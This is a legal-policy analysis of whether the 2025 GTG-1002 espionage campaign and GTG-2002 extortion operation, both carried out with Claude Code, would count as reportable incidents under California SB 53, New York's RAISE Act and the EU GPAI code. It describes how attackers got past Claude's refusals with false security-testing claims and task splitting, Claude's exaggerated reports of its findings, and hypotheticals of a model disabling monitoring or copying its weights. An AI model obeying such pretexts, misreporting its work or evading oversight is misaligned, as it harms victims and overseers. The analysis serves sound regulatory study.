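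The missing evidence also raises the question of who characterizes the facts. Under SB 53, the developer decides in the first instance whether an intrusion is reportable, and it holds the logs that show how often a person stepped in. A company may prefer to stress its model's autonomy in publicity, but it has reason to stress the attackers' supervision when it considers its legal duties. SB 53 limits this to some extent. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable. A company that announced an attack "without substantial human intervention" and then told the state that human supervision had been meaningful would need to explain the discrepancy. It might be able to, since "substantial" and "meaningful" are different words,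 but the state would need the logs to judge whether the explanation was true.

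## The 2025 espionage campaign: losses, control and deception under state law

The campaign probably does not meet the autonomy element, because GTG-1002's operators approved its main escalations. The other tests still matter, because a court could disagree and because the definition of catastrophic risk can instead be met through the evasion element, which does not depend on oversight. However, neither law was in force in September 2025.

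### Whether the laws would have covered the model

Anthropic said the attackers used Claude Code but did not specify which version of Claude it ran or how much computing power went into training that model. Outside estimates conflict. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the threshold of 10^26 operations several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which would mean that no Claude model qualified. But it also lists Anthropic among five to eight companies that the law currently covers, and a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a model above the threshold or starting to train one. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer, counts three models above the threshold, from developers like OpenAI and xAI. It seems to describe an earlier draft of the bill, since it mentions a power, absent from the enacted law, for California's attorney general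 to adjust the definitions.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), posted that December, the company described itself as a frontier AI developer and released the framework that SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. It would have had little reason to do so without a frontier model or plans to train one. But this does not show which of its models qualified as frontier models by September, so it is plausible but unproven that the test was met.

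The gap matters less for SB 53's whistleblower protections. They cover foundation models of any size, so an employee who disclosed a catastrophic risk from Claude would not have to prove a figure that only the company knows.

Deployment is much easier to show. Both laws define it as making a model available to a third party for use, and Anthropic does this through Claude Code, where customers give the model tasks to carry out. The exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not apply, since the attackers claimed to be testing the security of other people's networks, not the model. They lied to get the model's cooperation, but this does not help Anthropic because neither law requires the third party to be honest.

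### Claude's part in the harm

The developer's deployment must also contribute materially to the harm. On Anthropic's account it plainly did, because Claude did most of the tactical work. The operators would otherwise have had to do that work themselves or find another model.

That last possibility gives a developer its best objection. Anthropic itself thought that other frontier models probably behave in similar ways, so perhaps the attackers would have breached the same targets anyway. Some risk modelers do subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, separates this baseline from the additional harm that AI enables. But the statutes require only a material contribution, which is less than a decisive one, and a model's contribution can be material even if the attackers could have used another model.

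The New York State Senate's text preserves a large developer's right to assert that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 has no such clause. Under New York's clause, Anthropic would presumably argue that the spies were responsible. But the clause only preserves the right to make that argument, and a human criminal's guilt does not make the model's contribution immaterial.

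GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, so a developer might invoke two of the exclusions. One removes risks from information that a model outputs if people could find much the same information elsewhere. It does not fit this campaign, because Claude ran the tools and the harm came from what they did inside the victims' networks. It would fit if Claude had merely explained how to run a scanner, since manuals for these tools are all over the internet. The developer could reply that a model only ever outputs text, so even a command is information. But some of that text had no public equivalent, because Claude wrote attack code for particular weaknesses and mapped internal networks that outsiders could not see. If a command counted as public information whenever a textbook contained something similar, the exclusion would also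 remove a great deal of automated hacking from a definition that lists cyberattacks by name.

The other exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The attackers' own framework is a stronger candidate for the "other software" than the scanners are, because it tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. But the framework adapted its requests to what Claude discovered, and Anthropic found that the framework's custom parts mostly connected existing tools. Anthropic might have been able to rely on the exclusion if the framework had made all the decisions and Claude had only filled in details. The exclusion would also be a serious defense if, for instance, a model polished the wording of an email and conventional malware carried out the rest of the intrusion.

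### Putting a price on stolen secrets

Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries, so the campaign could reach the harm threshold only through property losses of more than $1 billion. It gave no loss figure and described the stolen material in general terms, as proprietary information from a technology company and user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data from other victims.

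Both laws count intangible property, which should include a secret formula or a chip design. A thief who copies a file leaves the original behind, so the owner has not lost it in the everyday sense. The owner could still claim a loss, since a trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, and copying can end that exclusivity for good. Because the laws cover "damage to, or loss of, property", the owner could also argue that a secret is damaged when it is worth less than before.

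The laws exclude a fall in the value of equity, which supports the second answer. Shareholders still own their shares when the price falls, so legislators would not have needed this exclusion if a loss of value could never count. They may have added it only as a precaution, as drafters often do, but it still suggests that a fall in the value of other intangible property can count even if the owner keeps the property.

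Courts measure damages for stolen trade secrets in several ways, which can give very different amounts. Suppose a chemical company spent $600 million developing a process that it expects to earn $1.5 billion in extra profit. A foreign rival gets a copy and takes a fifth of that profit.

| Measure | Result in the example | Fit with "damage to, or loss of, property" |
|---|---|---|
| Full value of the secret | $1.5 billion | Poor, because the company still has the process and most of the profit |
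| Fall in its value to the owner | $300 million | Good |
| Cost of developing it | $600 million | Doubtful, because the company still has what it paid for |
| What the rival saved on research | Up to $600 million | Poor, because this is the rival's gain |
| A reasonable license fee | Whatever the two would have agreed | Doubtful, because the fee may be far from the owner's actual loss |

Only the secret's full value exceeds $1 billion, and it is the right measure only if the theft makes the secret worthless, for example because the thief publishes it. The fall in value best fits the statute's wording, but in espionage it may be small. A spy agency that reads a company's files and never passes them to a competitor may cost the company very little. Secrets taken from a government agency usually have no market price, even when their theft harms national security. Stolen passwords are worth little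 once the victim has changed them, and it is debatable whether the staff time spent changing them is property damage.

The fall in a company's share price may be the only public estimate of what a breach cost. But it cannot be used to value the stolen secret, because that would count the loss in share value that the law excludes.

Nothing published comes close to showing a loss above $1 billion, which the attorney general would have to prove in an enforcement action. Such a loss is conceivable, because GTG-1002 got into major technology companies, and the designs for a leading chip could be worth that much. Anthropic also saw evidence that the group handed its access to other teams, so further thefts may have followed. But if the "handful" of successful break-ins was five, losses would have to average more than $200 million per break-in, even if all five counted as one incident, which is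 doubtful.

### A manipulated model and its developer's control

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the attackers falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. This raises the legal question of whether Claude then evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user."

The argument that Claude evaded control relies on the word "or". Evading the control of either the developer or the user is enough, so the fact that the operators stayed in charge does not rebut it. Anthropic had set limits on Claude's behavior, and for a while Claude acted outside them without the company knowing. Someone who cares about results more than motives could say that Anthropic had lost control of its model.

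The definition requires the model itself to evade control, but in this case the users did the evading. They lied to Claude about their purpose, and it carried out the tasks they gave it. Anthropic also kept the most important means of control, since it was able to close the accounts once it noticed the activity. It reported no attempt by Claude to resist the closures or hide from its monitoring.

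Treating manipulation as evasion would also mean that the demanding autonomy element hardly ever mattered. Almost anyone who wants a well-guarded commercial model to commit a crime must first get around its safeguards, so nearly all such crimes would satisfy the evasion element, however closely a person supervised them. Perversely, the developers who took the least care would be the least likely to have a model that "evaded" them, because a model without safeguards gives users nothing to get around.

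The legislature's findings support the same reading. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, they list "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as separate dangers, which match the three entries in the definition fairly well. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, also summarizes the evasion element as "loss of control". That phrase does not naturally describe a user tricking a model into doing what he wants.

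There is little doubt that the operators kept control of Claude. It exaggerated its findings, but unreliable reporting is not in itself a loss of control. Although it also took actions between approvals that nobody had specifically ordered, the operators could still stop it at each approval point.

The answer might be different if Claude had itself worked against Anthropic, for example by disabling Anthropic's monitoring of the operators' sessions because they told it to. Claude would still have carried out the evasion, and the law's text has no exception for evasion at a user's request.

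### Who deceived whom

Disabling the monitoring by deception could also count as a critical safety incident under the deception category, which covers only a model's deception of its developer. The deception in the real campaign was of other kinds. The operators deceived Claude, and by disguising each task they also made the attack harder for Anthropic to detect. Claude's invented findings misled the operators.

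Anthropic attributed Claude's false claims to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact. Its investigators presumably had to work out which of the break-ins in Claude's records had really happened, but an error that happens to confuse a developer is not a technique for subverting monitoring.

The category for breaches of model weights also does not apply, since the attackers accessed Claude as customers and nothing suggests that they obtained its weights. The category for loss of control does not apply because nobody was hurt. The only remaining category is harm from a materialized catastrophic risk. On the narrow reading of that phrase, the losses would have to exceed $1 billion. On the broad reading, a smaller loss would be enough, but only if the campaign was the kind of event the definition describes. A court would have to find that the operators'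 oversight was not meaningful, that Claude was a frontier model, and that the campaign carried a real prospect of a billion-dollar loss. Anthropic therefore probably would not have had to report the campaign in either state.

### What the campaign shows about the risk

SB 53's framework duties began only in January 2026, but an intrusion from 2025 is still evidence of what models can foreseeably do later.

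The evidence on autonomy is fairly strong. The approval gates were part of the attackers' own software, and removing them would probably have taken little programming. The attackers needed human review largely because Claude was unreliable, and developers constantly try to make their models more reliable. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded from a database of malicious uses that cyberattacks were becoming more autonomous. By then its Claude Mythos Preview model could carry out complete attacks on small, poorly defended company networks, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. After that, a developer could hardly argue that an unattended cyberattack was unforeseeable.

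It is harder to say whether such an attack could foreseeably cost $1 billion. An agent that can create a hidden account in a company's database may also be able to corrupt the database, so the campaign is relevant to sabotage as well as theft. But most of the campaign's break-in attempts failed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, cites a March 2026 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, but adds that capabilities were still advancing.

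*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* offers one way to combine such facts, which is to break cyber risk into representative scenarios, link benchmark scores to the numbers in each, and calibrate the result with public incident data. GTG-1002 could provide rough figures for how often such attacks succeed and how much human labor they need, but not for losses.

### Duties under a published framework

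A framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on that decision, and what would lead it to revise the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company's framework commits it to reassess its safeguards after any serious misuse for hacking, a campaign like GTG-1002's would trigger that commitment even though no report was due. A company that ignored the commitment could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

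SB 53's weakness is that companies write their own commitments. ARI objected that the law does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk even after identifying one, and that a company could lawfully publish a framework that promises essentially nothing. It also saw no systematic way for the state to check compliance. A developer must apply the safeguards its framework promises, but ARI is right that the law sets no minimum. ARI preferred New York's original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards, but the 2026 replacement dropped that requirement.

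The frameworks that California and New York now require differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, so a vague framework might satisfy California but not New York.

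Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, five weeks after its report on GTG-1002. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first major AI company to set out such plans. The framework covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it sorts models into tiers by their capabilities in these areas. This went further than the company's voluntary safety policy. In November, that policy provided for ongoing assessment of cyber capabilities but had no formal threshold for them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). GTG-1002 may have influenced the change, but SB 53 would have required Anthropic to address autonomous cyberattacks anyway.

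The same framework serves as Anthropic's compliance document for the EU code, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The code covers models that help human hackers, so a framework written for both regimes cannot deal only with unattended attacks. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. California has not settled whether the penalty also applies to promises about other risks in the same document. If Anthropic broke a promise about closely supervised hacking, it could argue that the promise lay outside the framework as SB 53 defines it. The state could answer that Anthropic had published one document to comply with the law and had to follow all of it.

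Incidents can also change a company's stated view of the risk. The system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low" because recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain. That rating concerns models acting against their developer's wishes, which GTG-1002's campaign did not involve, but a company could make a similar revision after misuse.

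Some of Anthropic's later safeguards address the lie that GTG-1002 told. After the campaign, the company improved its classifiers, programs that screen for misuse of the model, and began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks. It limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners, so it checked who users were before the model had to judge their claims. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public, and Anthropic set its classifiers to block some legitimate security work to allow a wider safety margin. However, the system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. GTG-1002's campaign began with such a claim, so an assessor who took the campaign seriously would have to explain why the other safeguards make up for this.

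## The 2025 espionage campaign under the EU code

Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's were in force when Anthropic detected GTG-1002's campaign. The main obstacle under state law is whether people meaningfully oversaw Claude. That question mostly doesn't matter under the EU code, because the code covers models that help human attackers. The remaining questions are whether the campaign is an example of a risk the code names and whether Anthropic had to report it as an incident.

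### Which rules applied in September 2025

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began about six weeks before the campaign was detected. Anthropic had announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the code. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier has since confirmed that the company committed to follow it, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Engages EU on Cybersecurity AI Models*. The Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, including American companies such as Anthropic.

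It is less certain that the duties covered the model the attackers used. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they applied immediately to models released on or after August 2, 2025, but Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers of older models until August 2027 to comply. In September 2025, Anthropic was offering models released before and after that date, and it has not said which one GTG-1002 used. If it was an older model, Anthropic could argue that it had no legal duty to report yet, although the code's commitment on incident reporting does not distinguish between old and new models.

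The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026. Fining Anthropic for not reporting in 2025 would punish conduct from before the Commission could enforce them, so a fine seems unlikely even if the texts required a report.

### Matching the campaign to cyber offence

Signatories have to assess cyber offence because it is on the code's list, even if nobody has ever used their models for hacking. A real campaign helps show how serious the risk is and what form it takes. The table compares GTG-1002's campaign with each part of the code's definition.

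| Part of the definition | What happened in the campaign | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale attacks | The group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful | Arguable |
| Sophisticated attacks | A custom framework ran mostly ordinary tools | Arguable |
| Lower barriers to entry | The attackers were probably capable hackers already | Weak |
| Greater potential impact | A few people could attack many targets | Good |
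| Automated vulnerability discovery | Claude found weaknesses in live systems | Good |
| Exploit generation | Claude wrote code to take advantage of them | Good |
| Operational use | Claude moved through networks and extracted data | Good |
| Attack scaling | Claude worked on several targets at once | Good |

The definition is met if a model significantly lowers barriers to entry *or* significantly increases the potential impact, and Anthropic's account supports the second condition. The campaign fits the first poorly, because a state-sponsored group presumably knew how to break into companies before it had Claude, so its success is little evidence of what an amateur could do.

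The campaign's scale and sophistication are harder to settle. It was fairly small if measured by successful break-ins, and the critics who pointed to its standard tools would call it unsophisticated. However, the code's definition of cyber offence "includes" significantly increasing the impact of offensive operations, and its glossary treats whatever follows "including", or another form of the word, as the minimum that a term covers. On that basis, a model that significantly increases this impact presents the listed risk, without separate proof that a particular campaign was large or sophisticated enough.

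### The characteristics of a systemic risk

The code lists cyber offence in general as a systemic risk. In doubtful cases, though, its recitals refer back to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, so a company that thought this campaign too minor to count could base its argument on the three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1.

The code requires the risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Claude was among those models in September 2025, and Anthropic believed that other frontier models would behave similarly. The framework depended on a model that could choose among tools, interpret their results and decide what to try next, even if network scanners and password crackers, which don't need a frontier model to run, did much of the damage. There is little evidence that only leading models could direct an intrusion this way in 2025, because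 nobody has published a test of the framework with weaker ones.

High-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving, so an attack that needed a leading model in 2025 may be possible with an ordinary one a year or two later. On a strict reading, the risk would then no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though more people could cause it. The recitals call for a purposive reading, which is a good reason to avoid that result.

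Foreseeable harm to public security can be enough to meet the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market. Claude is sold across the EU, and the group's targets included government agencies and chemical manufacturers, so similar attacks in Europe were foreseeable. The requirement could be met even if no European organization was among the victims. Article 55(1) of the Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level" that may stem from a model's use, which concerns possible effects in the EU more than the location of a particular attack.

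The campaign fits less well with the requirement that the impact can spread at scale across the value chain. That phrase naturally describes a flaw in a model that reappears in every product built on it. GTG-1002 used Claude Code directly, and the harm did not pass through anyone else's product. One could answer that the attackers were building on the model by writing a framework around it, and that any other customer could have done the same. This reading stretches the phrase, but the code must rely on something like it, because otherwise it could not list cyber offence at all.

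Appendix 1.2.2 adds contributing characteristics, which strengthen the case but are not essential to it. Two of them are asymmetric impact, where a few people can do disproportionate harm, and high velocity, where harm can happen faster than anyone can respond. The campaign had both to some degree, although Anthropic managed to stop it. A third, difficulty of reversal, fits espionage well because a victim cannot make stolen information secret again.

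A company would have little basis for leaving GTG-1002 out of its assessment of cyber offence. The reporting duty is much less clear.

### When a breach is reportable

Measure 9.3 of the code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Three of its four headings cover outcomes listed in Article 3(49) of the Act, which defines a serious incident. The remaining heading, "a serious cybersecurity breach", is not in the Act's definition, and it expressly includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, by an intruder or by the model itself.

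On one reading, the code makes a serious breach reportable in itself. Measure 9.3 lists the breach with deaths and disrupted infrastructure and introduces them all with the same words, so it appears to treat the breach as an outcome like the others. The example of stolen weights supports this reading. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might not yet have hurt anyone or damaged anything, but the drafters presumably wanted it reported before any harm occurred.

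The drafters also seem to have included breaches deliberately. Article 73 of the Act, which governs incident reports for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, has deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days. The code has the same three and adds a five-day deadline for breaches alone.

On the other reading, the breach heading sets only the timing of a report, and the definition in Article 3(49) still determines whether a company must report at all. Commitment 9, which contains the measure, covers "serious incidents". The Act defines that term, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority over any competing interpretation. A company would then not have to report a break-in that led to none of the four outcomes, however serious the breach.

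Neither text explains how to reconcile the two. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, but its method is useful here. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, the purpose, and general principles such as *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect.

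The five-day deadline would still have a purpose if some serious breaches were not reportable, which weakens the *effet utile* argument for making all of them reportable. Suppose intruders use a model to break into a company and wreck $20 million worth of machinery. Serious harm to property has a 15-day deadline, but because the harm came from a cyberattack, the provider would have to report within five days. The heading makes sense as a shorter deadline for incidents that are already serious, though on this reading the example of self-copied weights has little purpose.

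The surrounding text favors this narrower reading, although the purpose favors the wider one. The glossary's priority rule probably settles the question in favor of the narrower reading, because the drafters wrote the rule for this sort of conflict. A company could promise more than the Act requires, and one could argue that signatories did, but that argument is difficult because they accepted the priority rule in the same document. It would also be odd to penalize a company under the Act for not reporting something that the Act does not define as an incident.

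The Commission's reporting template does not resolve the conflict. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission published the form on November 4, 2025, to help companies show that they comply with the Act when reporting incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. The form follows the code's list of required information. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, its fields cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the company's response and the root cause. The field for "the resulting harm" fits the narrower reading slightly better, but this is weak evidence because a victim whose files were stolen has also suffered some kind of harm.

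Practice in 2026 points towards reporting in doubtful cases. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, discusses a report to the Commission about a wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, which did not obviously cause any of the four outcomes. Hennis points to a recital in the code that says reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report when it is unsure. However, a cautious company's decision to report does not show that the law required it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

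### Whether the theft led to a listed outcome

If a breach is not enough by itself, the campaign's status under the code depends on what GTG-1002's break-ins led to. Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm to their health. There was also no sign of serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, since spies normally leave systems running to avoid attention. The remaining possibilities are harm to property and infringements of fundamental-rights obligations.

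The most detailed official guidance on these terms is *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which covers high-risk systems. The Commission published it on September 26, 2025, with a notice titled *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. The draft expressly excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk, but it interprets the same provision, Article 3(49). The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies subject to both regimes to align their reporting where they can. According to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, an AI Office roadmap listed guidance on serious incident reporting as due in 2026.

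For property, one factor in the draft is whether damage stops the owner from using the thing for its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. These criteria work for a machine but poorly for a trade secret, which usually has no purchase price and which the owner can still use after a thief has copied it. Another factor, whether the owner can restore the property to its former state, helps the victim of espionage because nothing can make a copied secret exclusive again. Still, most of the factors describe physical damage, and a company that relied on the draft could reasonably have concluded that copying files was not serious harm to property. SB 53 expressly covers intangible property, so the EU test may be narrower on this point, even though it has no $1 billion threshold.

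### Stolen personal data as a fundamental-rights breach

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to the protection of personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exists largely to protect that right. Breaking the GDPR can therefore infringe "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives privacy violations by financial firms' AI systems as an example of such an infringement.

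GTG-1002 took user credentials, and a username tied to an identifiable employee is personal data. But the Act refers to the infringement of an obligation, so someone must have broken a rule that applied to them. The victims are unlikely to have done so, because the GDPR requires organizations to take appropriate security measures, and a skilled intruder can get past appropriate measures. The attackers had no right to the data, but the GDPR covers organizations outside the EU only in certain cases, such as when they monitor the behavior of people in the EU. It is debatable whether it covers a foreign spy group's theft of passwords.

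The scale of the theft matters too, because the draft guidance would require a report only if an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations significantly interferes with Charter rights on a large scale. Its examples are discriminatory hiring, discriminatory credit scoring, and biometric systems that often misidentify people of certain ethnic backgrounds. Article 3(49) itself does not require such an infringement to be "serious", although it does require this of other kinds of harm, so without the guidance it could be read to cover an infringement involving a single person's data.

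Stealing a few hundred passwords would probably not meet that standard, but stealing a database of several million customers might. The campaign could have been a serious incident on this ground, but nothing published shows that it was, because Anthropic has not disclosed how many people's data the group took.

### Causation and human decisions

If one of the outcomes occurred, Claude's part in it would be easy to establish. Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to the harm. Under the draft guidance, an AI system causes a harm if the harm in its concrete form would not have happened without the incident. That test would be met even if the spies might have stolen similar files with another company's model, because a different theft would not be the same concrete harm.

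Human approval does not break the chain of causation either. The draft's examples of indirect causation include a doctor who relies on a faulty AI analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis. The doctor makes the final decision, but the AI system still counts as a cause. GTG-1002's operators similarly approved the campaign's major steps. Their approval probably takes the campaign outside SB 53's autonomy element, but it does not rule out indirect causation here.

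The draft limits causation to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Anthropic could hardly argue that hacking was unforeseeable, because it had signed a code that lists cyber offence. The code's glossary also defines the use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", with no exception for criminals.

A better objection is that nothing malfunctioned, because Claude competently did what its users asked. But the Act covers an "incident or malfunctioning", and the draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so Claude's cooperation was unexpected from the company's point of view. The draft also counts as a malfunction an AI system's failure to perform as intended under foreseeable misuse, which arguably describes a safeguard that fails because users lied.

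### The deadlines

The deadlines in Measure 9.3 run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. Anthropic said it detected the activity in mid-September, without giving an exact date, and then investigated for 10 days. If it detected the activity on September 15, the deadlines for an initial report would have been roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Time allowed | Counting from detection (September 15) | Counting from the end of the investigation (September 25) |
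|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | September 17 | September 27 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | September 20 | September 30 |
| Death | 10 days | September 25 | October 5 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a fundamental-rights infringement | 15 days | September 30 | October 10 |

The right starting point probably lies between the two, on the day Anthropic first had good reason to believe that one of the break-ins was real. Anthropic knew immediately that Claude was involved in something suspicious, since it saw the activity on its own service. But it may not have known that any break-in had succeeded, because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. The code starts the clock once a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach, so the company cannot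 wait for proof.

The low standard applies only to the link between the model and the harm. A minor breach still does not count as serious, and if the narrower reading is right, the incident must still involve one of the outcomes listed in the Act. The standard mainly keeps a company from spending weeks on forensic work before it tells the regulator anything. An initial report can have gaps as long as the company records what it does not yet know, so Anthropic could have reported within five days without naming every victim. It could also have combined similar incidents among the campaign's approximately 30 targets into one report.

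Anthropic published its report on November 13, 2025, 34 days after the latest date in the table and too late to serve as the initial report. An initial report filed on time would have had to be private. The Commission's template did not exist yet, but the code already listed the information the template would cover.

After its first report, a signatory has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. An incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Banning the accounts probably did not resolve the incident, since Anthropic went on to improve its misuse classifiers. If Anthropic had resolved it by the day it published, the final report would have been due by January 12, 2026.

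### What is publicly known about a report

There is no public sign that Anthropic reported the campaign to the AI Office. In its published account, Anthropic mentions notifying authorities but does not name them. This is weak evidence that no report exists, because the AI Office must keep information it receives under the code confidential. The public learned of OpenAI's report on the wiki because the Commission confirmed it, but the Commission did not say when it received the report.

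The EU AI Office's known inquiries concern events other than the 2025 campaign. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, describes requests to the two companies about intrusions by their agents in the summer of 2026.

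It is also unclear whether any victim was in the EU, because Anthropic named neither the organizations nor their countries. The targets included large technology companies and financial institutions, so some probably had offices or customers in Europe, but that is a guess. Article 3(49) does not limit where a death or property damage has to happen, so on its plain wording a provider might have to report harm outside Europe to the AI Office. Location matters more for stolen personal data, because the GDPR can be breached only where it applies, and for deciding whether a national authority should also receive the report.

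### Near misses and model reports

If the campaign was not a serious incident, it was almost certainly a near miss, because it could easily have become one. Claude had access to several organizations' internal networks and could change some of the data it found. A different instruction, or a mistake in an important database, might have permanently destroyed records. The draft guidance treats the permanent loss of patient data or financial transactions as an irreversible disruption when critical infrastructure depends on them.

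Hennis notes that the AI Act does not mention near misses. They do not trigger Measure 9.3's deadlines, but they can require a signatory to update its Model Report and reassess its model. A signatory gives the AI Office this report before releasing a model, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, and it lists near misses among the examples. The signatory must then also repeat its full assessment of the model's systemic risks. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this, and then five business days to give the AI Office the confirmed update.

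Measure 7.6 lists near misses without qualification, whereas the code's rule on reassessing a company's whole safety framework mentions only those likely to indicate unacceptable risks. But Measure 7.6 requires an update only if the explanation has been *materially* undermined, so a single failed phishing email written with Claude would not be enough. GTG-1002's campaign was much more serious. Its operators got around Claude's refusals with a false story about security testing, and the code requires safeguards to be robust against such attempts, so any explanation that relied on those refusals needed to be reexamined.

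If the attackers used a model from before August 2025, there may have been no Model Report to update. Anthropic would still have had to consider the campaign when assessing later models, because the code requires signatories to take account of near misses involving similar models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, days after its investigation would have ended. The public does not know whether its assessment of that model covered the campaign, since the code requires companies to publish at most a summary of their Model Reports.

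The duty also extends to Anthropic's competitors. The code defines a similar model as one that a signatory assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities and tendencies, whichever company made it. Anthropic's November 2025 report said other developers' frontier models could probably do much the same thing. After the report, OpenAI, which had signed the code that year, had reason to ask whether its own explanations of acceptable risk still held, even though GTG-1002 is not known to have used its models.

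## Criminal campaigns: data extortion in 2025 and mass intrusions in 2026

Criminals who break into networks for money cause losses that are easier to count than those from espionage, because a ransom is a specific sum of money. They also tend to attack many victims, so the single-incident element matters more for them than it did for GTG-1002.

### The extortion case of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published a month before the company detected GTG-1002, describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, may have affected 17 or more organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and a defense contractor.

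Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though a few were higher. Anthropic did not report how much victims paid. If all 17 had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the harm threshold.

Claude did much of the work. It scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, collected passwords, disguised a hacking tool so that Microsoft's antivirus software would miss it, and selected which files to copy. It then used the stolen financial records to estimate what each victim could pay, wrote a tailored ransom note, and set the note to appear when the victim's machines started up. The operator supplied a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, rules for ranking targets, and a false claim that the work was authorized security testing.

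Both state laws cover conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A person in Claude's place who chose the files, set the ransom, wrote the threat and put it on the victim's screen would be as guilty as whoever gave the orders. California's penal code defines extortion as obtaining property through force or fear, so a demand that nobody pays is strictly an attempt. The distinction hardly matters here because the break-ins already count as cyberattacks. The extortion and theft provisions matter more when there is no break-in, for example if an agent tricks people into sending it money, which would be theft by false pretense.

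The crimes therefore fit the definition, but the autonomy element applies to extortion and theft as well as cyberattacks. Some evidence suggests that Claude was working alone. Anthropic wrote that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions. The company's Jacob Klein said it was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic published to illustrate the case, the user had switched off confirmation prompts and told Claude to move on to the next victim when it finished.

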